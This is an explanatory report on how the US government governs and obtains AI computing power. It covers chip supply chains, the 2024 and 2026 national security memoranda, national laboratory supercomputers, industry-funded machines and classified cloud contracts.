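# Compute governance in US national security policy: how government uses AI chips and supercomputing access

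## Why computing power gives government a hold on AI

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, that it runs on. A government can supply compute, withhold it or monitor it, and the United States does all three to some extent. It does so partly because its armed forces and intelligence agencies want AI for their own use, and partly because it wants to keep rivals from getting the strongest systems. Two presidential memoranda frame the policy for national security agencies. President Biden signed the first, NSM-25, in October 2024, and President Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 in June 2026. Much of the remaining policy is in export rules, procurement law and research programmes, most of which predate the memoranda.

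### Chips, training and inference

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the program that uses them. Training produces the weights by passing huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusting the numbers a little each time. Inference means running the finished model, for instance when a chatbot writes a reply. Both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip is a processor that does many of them at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, which descend from chips for drawing computer graphics. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Developers connect thousands of these chips into a cluster, housed in a data centre, an industrial building with a heavy supply of electricity and cooling.

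A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Colossus, the leading AI cluster in March 2025, belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 AI chips and a top speed of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), so each chip could perform about 10^15 operations a second. Running at full speed for a day (86,400 seconds), one chip would perform roughly 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP and the whole cluster 1.7 × 10^25. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, and the paper assumes they reach 40% of it.

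So far, models have become more capable fairly predictably as training compute has increased. As developers increase compute, data and model size, a model's error on its training task falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. The curve is less useful for predicting when a particular skill will appear. Even so, developers have kept adding compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from spending more money on more chips.

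Training and inference also show different patterns of chip use. A large training run ties up thousands of chips in one place for weeks or months. Answering a single question takes very little compute, and a copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips. But models answer so many questions that inference already used most AI compute when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Amazon's cloud division had put inference at 90% of its workload.

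### From design to data centre

The supply chain begins with design. Nvidia and its competitor AMD employ tens of thousands of people and take a year or longer to design a leading chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The designer then sends a factory, or fab, a set of files describing the chip's physical layout.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all advanced AI chips. It builds the circuits in layers on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across. Printing the finest patterns requires lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some engineers think older machines could print the same patterns, but considerably less efficiently.

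A processor is useless without memory close by. High-bandwidth memory, made mainly by SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. TSMC joins the memory and processor in a single package using a process it calls CoWoS. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, tracks wafers, packaging and memory in *AI Chip Components*. In March 2026, it concluded in its *Data Insights* that packaging and memory, rather than the processors themselves, had held back AI chip output in 2025.

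The companies at the end of the supply chain fill data centres with chips and rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this cloud market outside China.

Design is the stage that has become less concentrated. Around 2023 Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the computing capacity of all AI chips, including those Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI found that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled because more of them were powerful models. This matters less than it might to a government that wants few points to watch, because the competing designs are mostly made in the same Taiwanese fabs.

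Several of the narrowest points in the AI supply chain lie outside the United States. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate the countries where firms have their headquarters from the countries where production happens. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. They caution that neither a headquarters nor a production site is enough to establish that a government has control. The United States has a direct legal hold on the leading chip designers and cloud companies because they are based there, but it needs Taiwanese, Dutch and Korean firms for the rest. China also has some leverage. It is the origin of more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy and holds about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's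 reliance on China*.

### The case for compute as the point of control

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a range of universities and institutes, made the argument that most later work on compute governance draws on. The technical inputs to AI are data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has a published dataset or algorithm can easily copy it, and the original holder loses nothing. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. The weights of a trained model are just as easy to copy once they leak or the developer publishes them. Chips are different because they are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues identify four consequences of this difference.

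Large clusters are hard to hide. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households use, and buildings that large require permits, power lines and cooling plant. By July 2026 Epoch AI had listed more than 60 very large AI data centres, either running or under construction, which represented about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Outsiders can evidently find the largest sites, but most AI computing is elsewhere. Finding a building also reveals little about what runs inside it, as Sastry and colleagues concede. They add that a determined state might put a data centre underground.

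A chip's holder can also keep others from using it, which economists call excludability. Two users cannot have a chip's full capacity at the same time, and a cloud company can disconnect a customer at any time. Excludability depends on knowing who holds the chip, and the record on that since 2024 is mixed. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* reports an estimate that smugglers got more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

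Computing power is also easier to measure than the talent of a research team, for which no comparable unit exists. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections, and cloud companies already meter use to bill customers.

The fourth property is the concentrated supply chain, which makes the other three easier to exploit. A rule that binds a handful of firms can cover almost every advanced AI chip, and a buyer those firms refuse has few alternatives, since a new fab takes years to build. This property seems the most contingent of the four, because it depends on the current state of the industry, and a country cut off from TSMC has a strong incentive to build a substitute.

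Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four counts, well above any other input. They rate the finished model low for detection and measurement and only medium for exclusion, so they argue for acting while a model is still in training. Once the weights are stolen or published, copies can run on small numbers of chips almost anywhere, and a regulator who starts then has little to look for.

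### Three uses, and the authors' own warnings

The paper describes three ways a government could use this hold. The first is visibility, which means seeing who is building what. Cloud companies might report customers who run very large jobs, or chipmakers might record each sale in an international registry. The second is allocation, which means changing who has computing power. A state can lend it to university researchers or to projects on defence against cyberattacks, or deny it to a rival, in an attempt to change which AI systems exist and who gets them first. The third is enforcement, which means making sure rules are followed. The proposals for enforcement are the most speculative, and include chips with physical limits on how many can work together and hardware that will not start a very large training run until several parties consent. The paper's authors disagree about which of these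 measures would be desirable at all.

They also acknowledge that compute is a coarse basis for regulation, because the amount used to train a model is only a rough proxy for what the model can do and a rougher one for the harm it might cause. A narrow model trained on biological data may be dangerous with a small fraction of the compute used for a chatbot. Algorithms also improve, so the compute needed for any given ability falls each year, and a control that covers the right systems today will gradually miss others with the same abilities. Training might also spread across many smaller sites, which would weaken the argument that it is easy to detect.

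Other objections apply even if the controls work. A register of who computes what would attract spies and threaten privacy. A few companies and officials could end up with most of the power over chips, and countries cut off by a ban would have more reason to develop their own supply. Sastry and colleagues therefore want controls to exempt small-scale and ordinary computing, to be reviewed regularly, and to apply only where a government has good grounds to act before any harm occurs. National security policy often aims to stay ahead of a competitor, and almost any advanced chip bears on that aim, so the last condition is hard to maintain.

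### Who owns the world's AI computing

The newest figures by country come from customs records and estimates of domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calculated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share seems to be growing. A Taiwanese news report on the same release, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, gives 78% for the first half of 2026 alone. It also puts China at about 18% by number of chips, a higher share than its share of compute because it has weaker chips.

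Chinese officials and scientists use different figures. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a conference in September 2026 that China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46%. Li does not define "computing capacity", and a total that includes ordinary servers would show a smaller gap between the two countries. Epoch AI's estimate is a better guide for AI in particular, although customs records are a poor way to find smuggled goods.

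Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone has around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that is its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the strongest models, rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts those chips as belonging to the cloud companies. A regulator who wants to know about frontier training would therefore have to ask the cloud companies as well as the AI developers.

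Governments own little of the world's AI computing power, and their share has shrunk fast. In data that Pilz and colleagues gathered on some 500 AI supercomputers, governments and universities held about 60% of total performance in 2019 and private companies held just under 40%. By early 2025, the public share had fallen to about 15% and the company share had risen to about 80%, with joint projects making up the rest. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold each year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. The largest known public machine in March 2025, El Capitan at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true public share is probably lower.

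Growth in AI computing makes it harder for a government to regain a lost share. Emberson estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 every year since 2022. At that rate, a public machine that opened with 1% of the total would have about 0.3% a year later and 0.1% the year after that. A government that wants a lasting share has to keep buying computing power or find ways to use and direct what companies own.

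The US government has six main ways to influence AI through computing power. It supplies computing to its own agencies and to outside researchers, either from federal laboratories or by arrangement with cloud companies. It can claim priority under laws that put public orders ahead of private ones, and some in Congress would extend a similar preference to American buyers in general. It can deny chips to foreign buyers through export controls, which since 2022 have restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. Tracking is meant to establish whether exported chips are still where their buyers said they would be. Access rules deal with customers who rent chips through the cloud instead of buying them. Thresholds attach legal duties to models whose training used more than a set number of operations.

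## What the 2024 and 2026 national security memoranda say about computing

Biden's NSM-25 and Trump's NSPM-11 are mainly about how the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and, in Biden's version, outside scientists should get computing power. They hardly deal with keeping it from rivals. Biden's text is several times longer than Trump's and spreads its computing provisions over many subsections. Trump's has most of them in a single paragraph, which orders a plan that had not been made public by early December 2026.

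### NSM-25, October 2024

Biden (2024) observed in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* that recent AI depends on huge concentrations of specialised computing power, much of it in private hands. He concluded in section 3.1(d) that, to maintain its lead, the United States must keep developing the most sophisticated AI chips and building the most advanced computing infrastructure for AI. Section 3.1(e) divides the work among agencies.

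The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department, including its national laboratories, had to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned, built or renovated a computing facility. Where appropriate, they were to design and build facilities able to run frontier AI for scientific research and intelligence analysis. The requirement applied only to agencies with building or renovation plans, and those agencies could decide against AI after considering it. The clause set no deadline or size target.

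Biden also told the National Science Foundation to distribute computing, data and other resources through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme for researchers who could not otherwise afford them. It was intended for universities, nonprofits and independent researchers, including trusted collaborators abroad. The Foundation is a civilian science agency, so its inclusion in a national security memorandum reflects a broad view that national security requires a competitive research community in addition to well-equipped military and intelligence agencies.

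The Energy Department had 180 days to launch a pilot of "federated AI and data sources" for training, fine-tuning and inference at frontier scale. In federated training, several sites each train on the data they hold and exchange updates to the model's weights, so the data can stay where they are. This suits a department with laboratories in many states and sensitive data at some of them. A successful pilot might have had a drawback, though, because training spread over many sites would be harder to detect, as Sastry and colleagues had warned.

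The office of the White House Chief of Staff was to coordinate faster permits, approvals and incentives for building AI infrastructure. The same clause covers the clean power generation, transmission lines and fibre-optic links that data centres need, and ties the effort to the country's climate goals. Under another clause, the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies were to invest in strategic AI technologies at home and abroad, and to work out whether they needed new legal powers to do so.

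Section 3.2 covers weak points in the supply chain. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, had 180 days to identify "critical nodes" and list the most plausible ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise them. The agencies involved then had to reduce those risks. TSMC and ASML are obvious candidates for the list, but both are foreign companies, and the memorandum specifies no remedy.

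Smaller provisions also concern computing. Section 4.1(k) calls for guidance that would let agencies jointly buy and share access to general-purpose AI and its supporting infrastructure. Section 3.3 directs the Energy Department to develop infrastructure for classified tests of whether AI models add to nuclear and radiological risks, and to set up a pilot facility for similar tests of chemical and biological risks. It also directs agencies to support the use of high-performance computing for biosecurity, for example in software that screens orders for synthetic DNA.

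Trump took office in January 2025, before the 22 April deadline for both the supply-chain list and the federated pilot. He left NSM-25 formally in force for more than sixteen months before replacing it.

### NSPM-11, June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in section 3(f). Its main aim is to give national security staff the most advanced frontier models without delay, and Trump wants those models to come from several vendors. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), gives "surging demand" as a reason. More staff using larger models means more inference, and inference on secret material needs hardware that meets strict security rules.

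Section 4(b) addresses that need by requiring a roadmap to ensure that all parts of the national security enterprise have "adequate access to advanced computing resources". The President's science and technology adviser and the director of the Office of Management and Budget had 90 days to produce it, in coordination with the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). The national security enterprise includes the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role.

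The roadmap should provide for new high-security AI computing facilities able to support the next generation of AI systems at scale. It should also include an AI test range for national security uses, subject to appropriations. The wording is mandatory for the roadmap itself ("shall") but weaker for its contents ("should"), and there is no deadline for opening any facility.

The memorandum also does not define "adequate". One reason to leave it open is that AI computing is growing so fast that a fixed number of chips would soon look small. But without a definition, neither Congress nor the public can tell from the memorandum whether agencies have reached the goal.

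The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a forerunner of the test range, an AI and autonomy proving ground for the Pentagon. According to DefenseScoop, officials were to begin by defining the technical, geographic, security and resource requirements. The plan also recommended agreements to give the Pentagon priority access to computing in a national emergency, a recommendation that NSPM-11 does not include.

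Section 4(c) covers the security of privately owned computing. The Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA had 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The government might share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, and improve the physical and cyber security of data centres. It might also give AI companies technical support like that available to defence contractors. One named threat is malicious distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission.

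DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, highlighted the memo's instruction that agencies build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. Companies can decline these relationships. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that in September the vice president similarly praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

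The memorandum is much stricter about vendors' power to switch systems off. Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that national security staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, links this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The punctuation makes it unclear whether the exception for government approval applies to shutdowns as well as modifications. Nguyen reads the exception as covering both.

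Section 2(c) refers to AI systems and does not mention chips or cloud services, but it affects computing. A contract can penalise a cloud company for disconnecting an agency, but the company would still be able to do it, and the clause prohibits the capability itself. A strict reading would push agencies towards hardware they run themselves, which may be one use for the high-security facilities in section 4(b). Under a looser reading, a contractual promise and a second supplier in reserve would be enough.

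Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in section 2. They can do so "for default", when the contractor has failed to perform, or "for convenience", when the contractor is not at fault. The requirement extends to subcontractors, so it could apply to a cloud company that hosts another firm's model. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. In *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advised AI providers to expect the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

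Section 6(d) of the memorandum defines the "AI technology stack" as several layers, from data and models to applications, with a hardware layer that includes chips, servers, data-centre storage, cloud services and networking. Section 4(e) requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies across the whole stack, so Chinese chips and clouds are targets as well as Chinese models. The definition of "AI security" also covers the whole stack, so the baseline security practices required by section 5(e) apply to hardware. Section 4(d) assigns national security work to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI science programme.

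### What Trump kept, dropped and added

| Subject | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government computing facilities | Consider frontier AI when building or renovating | Roadmap in 90 days, including high-security facilities | Kept, with a deadline for the plan |
| Sharing between agencies | Guidance on shared AI and infrastructure | Access for the whole enterprise; joint data and model exchanges | Kept |
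| Test facilities | Nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological tests | AI test range for national security uses | Kept in a more general form |
| Supply chain | List of critical nodes and threats to them | Intelligence on foreign AI across the stack | List dropped |
| Civilian research computing | NAIRR | None | Dropped |
| Permits and clean energy | White House coordination | None | Dropped |
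| Federated training | Energy Department pilot | None | Dropped |
| Security of private data centres | General protection against foreign spying | Partnerships with willing companies | Made specific |
| Vendors' power to switch systems off | None | Ban, with contract termination | Added |

Trump narrowed the subject to what national security agencies themselves need. The list of recipients fits that change, since Biden addressed NSM-25 to the Secretary of Commerce and the director of the National Science Foundation, among many others, and Trump addressed NSPM-11 to neither.

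Trump's NSPM-11 drops research computing, but the administration has not necessarily abandoned the policy. The *2025 AI Action Plan* supports NAIRR and proposes a financial market in computing time so that academics and start-ups need not sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies. However, the plan only makes recommendations, and it is not backed by a presidential deadline on research computing.

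NSPM-11 also requires less reporting. Under NSM-25, seven departments and offices had to report in detail to the President on their work on all its tasks within 270 days, and then every year for at least five years. NSPM-11 requires agencies to review their guidance annually and report waivers, but it does not require a general progress report that would cover computing.

Neither memorandum reserves a quota of chips for the government, sets a compute threshold, or restricts exports, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regulates. Biden's memorandum defines a frontier model by its performance on public benchmarks and similar assessments, with no FLOP figure, while Trump's uses the term without defining it. The "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" in NSPM-11 is a group of AI experts from outside government whom agencies can call on for help, not a stockpile of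 chips.

### What needs Congress

A presidential memorandum is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. Trump can tell the Secretary of Energy to write a plan by a deadline and can dismiss a secretary who ignores the instruction. A private company has no duty to obey a memorandum, but the government can get it to act through a contract, the company's consent, or a power that Congress has already granted. NSPM-11 uses contracts in section 3(b) and consent in section 4(c).

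Both memoranda close with nearly identical provisions that set further limits. Neither memorandum changes the powers that statutes give agencies or creates a right that anyone could enforce in court, so a university denied computing time in 2025 could not have sued under NSM-25. Likewise, White House staff can press agencies to process permits faster but cannot waive requirements set by Congress or a state legislature. A later president can also cancel a memorandum in one sentence, as Trump did.

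Funding is the limit that most affects computing. Both memoranda apply "subject to the availability of appropriations", because only Congress can authorise spending from the Treasury. An agency can move some existing funds to AI and write a roadmap with its current staff, but a secure data centre needs land, power equipment and thousands of chips, which for most agencies requires a new appropriation. The Office of Management and Budget shares responsibility for the roadmap and assembles the President's budget request, so it can include the plan in that request, though Congress can still refuse to fund it.

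On 24 June 2026, less than three weeks after Trump signed NSPM-11, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency spending, including $67.1 billion for defence. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, found no dedicated money in the request for the June directives on AI. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without a breakdown. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and acknowledges a commercial interest. Although the article is about software, which the Pentagon mostly buys from operating accounts that the war with Iran had drained, and not about buildings or chips, it shows that the administration's first large spending request after the memorandum included no money specifically for carrying it out.

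Outside experts who broadly welcomed NSPM-11 also wanted Congress to act. Nguyen, at the Council on Foreign Relations, starts from the premise that the national security agencies run on computing that cloud companies built and own, and on models from private laboratories. In Nguyen's view, the government cannot outbuild those companies, so it tries to manage its dependence on them with large contracts, help with security, penalties for misconduct and a choice of rival vendors. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main elements of the memorandum into defence and intelligence legislation and to fund computing, talent and independent evaluation. Putting those elements into law would make them harder for the next president to undo.

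The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more favourable. Its president, Brad Carson, said the administration was right to focus on secure computing, technical talent and testing infrastructure (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). The group has also asked lawmakers to strengthen the AI provisions in the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Its earlier analysis of the Pentagon's AI drive had identified problems that more chips would not solve: too little attention to hiring experts and too many bureaucratic hurdles.

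Nguyen's diagnosis seems right about ownership, given how small the public share of AI computing has become. It also shows how modest section 4(b) is. A few secure facilities could handle the most sensitive work and give agencies a fallback if a supplier withdrew, but agencies would still depend on the companies that design the chips and train the models. NSPM-11 also favors commercial AI and reserves internal development for cases where a commercial product is unsuitable.

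### The roadmap since September

The 90-day deadline for the computing roadmap was 3 September 2026. By early December, officials had not published the roadmap or announced its completion, and the press had not reported that it was finished.

That silence is weak evidence that the work is late, because Section 4(b) directs officials to develop a roadmap but does not require them to publish it. The memorandum does anticipate publication of some other documents. Section 5(e), for example, requires four White House officials to review a joint strategy on AI risk "prior to publication". There are also ordinary reasons to classify a plan for secret computing facilities, since it would reveal their locations and capacity. Under Section 3(d), a classified annex to the memorandum was due on the same 90-day schedule, and it could contain computing provisions too.

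A voluntary framework for evaluating AI models, also a product of the June directives, followed this pattern. It met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials did confirm that the framework existed, but they have made no comparable public statement about the roadmap. Budget documents may eventually provide better evidence, because new facilities on the scale that section 4(b) describes would be hard to fund without some request to Congress, even if its details were classified.

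### Data centres in the August 2026 strategy

The administration did publish a related document on 18 August, two weeks before the roadmap was due. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) sets priorities for federal research that serves national security. Congress required such a strategy in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, noted that it was the first White House document with that title since 1995.

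Press coverage focused on the removal of data centres from the government's list of critical and emerging technologies, which is updated in an appendix. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* reported this and other removals, along with additions such as post-quantum cryptography. TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage* suggested a demotion in its headline, but the article noted that storage remains on the list under "data management".

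Judging by the text, the administration does not appear to have lost interest in AI computing. The White House list still includes high-performance supercomputing, "including for AI applications", along with technologies for high-security computing, specialised AI hardware and the security of the computing supply chain. A note on the list describes the subfields as examples of each area, not a complete set. The strategy itself names AI infrastructure as a field in which the country should train more technicians.

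The purpose of the list is a likelier explanation. It is meant to guide agencies' research and development, and under the strategy, agencies should complement private investment rather than compete with it. Companies are already spending heavily on data centres without federal research grants. Batteries also left the list, though the armed forces presumably still need them.

The passage on research infrastructure is more relevant to computing access. The White House includes "computational infrastructure" in this category, alongside laboratories and test facilities. It says each agency should review what it has, prioritize maintaining whatever supports national security, and coordinate with other agencies to share costs. Agencies should also open federal research infrastructure to American companies, including small ones, for work that fits national security needs. This is narrower than the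 access Biden wanted through NAIRR, because the work has to serve a security purpose and the passage does not offer access to universities.

The strategy does not mention NSPM-11 or its roadmap and sets no target for computing. It leaves the details to further plans for each listed technology, which the White House science office and the National Security Council will coordinate. The administration promises to work with Congress on funding and calls congressional support "essential".

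## How agencies obtain computing power for their own use

The roadmap that NSPM-11 ordered may change how agencies obtain computing power, but for now they use older arrangements. The Energy Department's laboratories own supercomputers, and many agencies rent commercial cloud services. Since late 2025, companies have also helped pay for machines at laboratories in return for a share of the computing power. The government is also offering federal land to private data-centre developers, though a lease does not necessarily give the government any computing power.

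### Supercomputers that laboratories own

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, nearly all of them run by contractors for the government. A laboratory takes several years to buy a large computer. Staff work out what their scientists need and invite bids. The winning manufacturer then adapts processors and software to the laboratory's programs before installing the machine. Congress appropriates money for the hardware, electricity and staff, and the laboratory controls who uses the machine.

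Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois run the department's largest machines for open science, meaning research intended for publication. Up to 60% of the machines' time goes to the winners of INCITE, a yearly competition open to universities, companies and laboratories. A second programme allocates most of the remainder according to the department's own priorities, and the laboratory directors keep a reserve. Users who publish their results pay nothing, but a company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost.

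Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia work mainly for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons. The United States stopped testing warheads in 1992, so these laboratories simulate how ageing warheads would behave. Weapons programmes get priority on Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer, which runs on a classified network. Livermore has a much smaller version, Tuolumne, for unclassified research. NNSA also buys standard clusters for everyday work. One of these, Lynx, entered service at Livermore in June 2026, according to *Cornelis-powered Lynx supercomputer enters service at LLNL, expanding NNSA computing capacity* (Chen, 2026).

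A laboratory with too many users rejects some proposals and queues the accepted jobs. It cannot quickly add capacity, because its next machine is usually years away. In July 2026, for example, NNSA (2026) expected two systems for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. Los Alamos intends to use Mission for classified weapons work and Vision for unclassified research.

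### Machines that companies help to pay for

In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a different arrangement with chipmakers and cloud companies. *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes it as "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry". The companies contribute money or equipment, the laboratory contributes expertise and scientific users, and both get some of the computing power. The department expected this to bring machines into service sooner than an ordinary purchase would.

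| Machine | Laboratory | Companies | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | AMD MI355X chips; 14th in the TOP500 ranking | Target early 2026; running in November 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | AMD MI430X chips | Delivery in 2028 |
| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Due in 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips; 200 megawatts | No date in the announcement |
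| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia, HPE | Nvidia Vera Rubin chips | Full deployment in 2027 and 2028 |

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) builds many of the laboratories' supercomputers. The table includes Mission and Vision for comparison because NNSA presented them as jointly designed machines and did not mention shared computing time. Argonne is installing three more AI systems with Nvidia, HPE and the contractor World Wide Technology, according to the laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*.

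Lux and Discovery together cost more than $1 billion, and Lux was due in early 2026, according to TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers*. AMD later expected work on Lux to start in October. Lux placed 14th in November's TOP500 ranking of supercomputers (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*), and Amir (2026) described it as live on 20 November in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. It therefore took about 13 months from announcement to service, which is longer than the partners promised but much faster than Discovery, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) expects in 2028.

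It is less clear who pays for these machines and who controls them. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, understands that AMD will buy time on Lux from Oak Ridge at a price that covers the laboratory's costs, which would leave Oak Ridge in control of the machine. The arrangement may be reversed for Equinox, which Lockwood thinks is an Oracle "dedicated region", a section of Oracle's cloud that the company installs in a customer's building. He finds it unclear who is paying for Solstice or where it will be located. The department's announcement of the two Argonne machines did not specify how the partners would divide the computing time or who would have priority if both wanted it at once.

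Solstice is the only machine on the list that approaches the scale of the large company clusters. Nvidia rates a Blackwell chip at roughly 2.3 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so Solstice would reach about 2.3 × 10^20, slightly more than xAI's Colossus had in March 2025 and about five times as much as El Capitan. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gives 2,200 exaflops, or 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second, for Solstice and Equinox combined. That is eleven times the Colossus figure, but it counts 4-bit operations, which are faster and less precise than the 16-bit operations developers have generally used for training. If the leading company systems have kept growing 2.7-fold a year, the largest is now five or six times the size of the March 2025 Colossus, and Solstice would have about a fifth of that system's speed even if it opened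 today.

### Renting from the cloud

An agency that rents computing pays for what it uses or reserves out of its operating budget, while the cloud company owns and runs the machines. In December 2022 the Pentagon signed its main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a ceiling of $9 billion. A military office describes what it needs, the four companies compete for the order, and the winner provides the computing from data centres it already has. The CIA signed a similar contract for the intelligence agencies in 2020.

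Agencies do secret work in classified regions, groups of data centres that a cloud company keeps separate from the internet and its other customers. Amazon opened the first top-secret region in 2014. In November 2025 it said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government, adding almost 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its classified and unclassified government regions. The Solstice supercomputer would use less than a sixth of that power.

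A cloud customer can add machines in minutes when the provider has spare capacity. When chips are scarce, an agency may have to wait unless it has reserved capacity, which it pays for even when the chips are idle. Classified cloud regions have less spare capacity because a provider cannot simply reassign machines to them from its public data centres. An agency that cannot get enough capacity might use a priority order, which compels the provider to serve it first, if the law allows one for its purpose.

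Companies also donate some cloud time. In October 2026, eleven companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). The total does not separate computing credits from AI tools. Microsoft's earlier $60 million pledge was itemized, with $40 million for cloud and AI credits over three years and the rest for engineering and other support. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, called it "a mere drop in the bucket".

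A company values computing credits at its own prices, so they may cost it much less than the announced amount. Credits also expire, and by then researchers may have built their work around one company's software. Host (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* that contributors hope for future revenue. Credits are useful for trying things out, but an agency that comes to depend on them will later need money in its budget to pay for computing.

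### Private data centres on federal land

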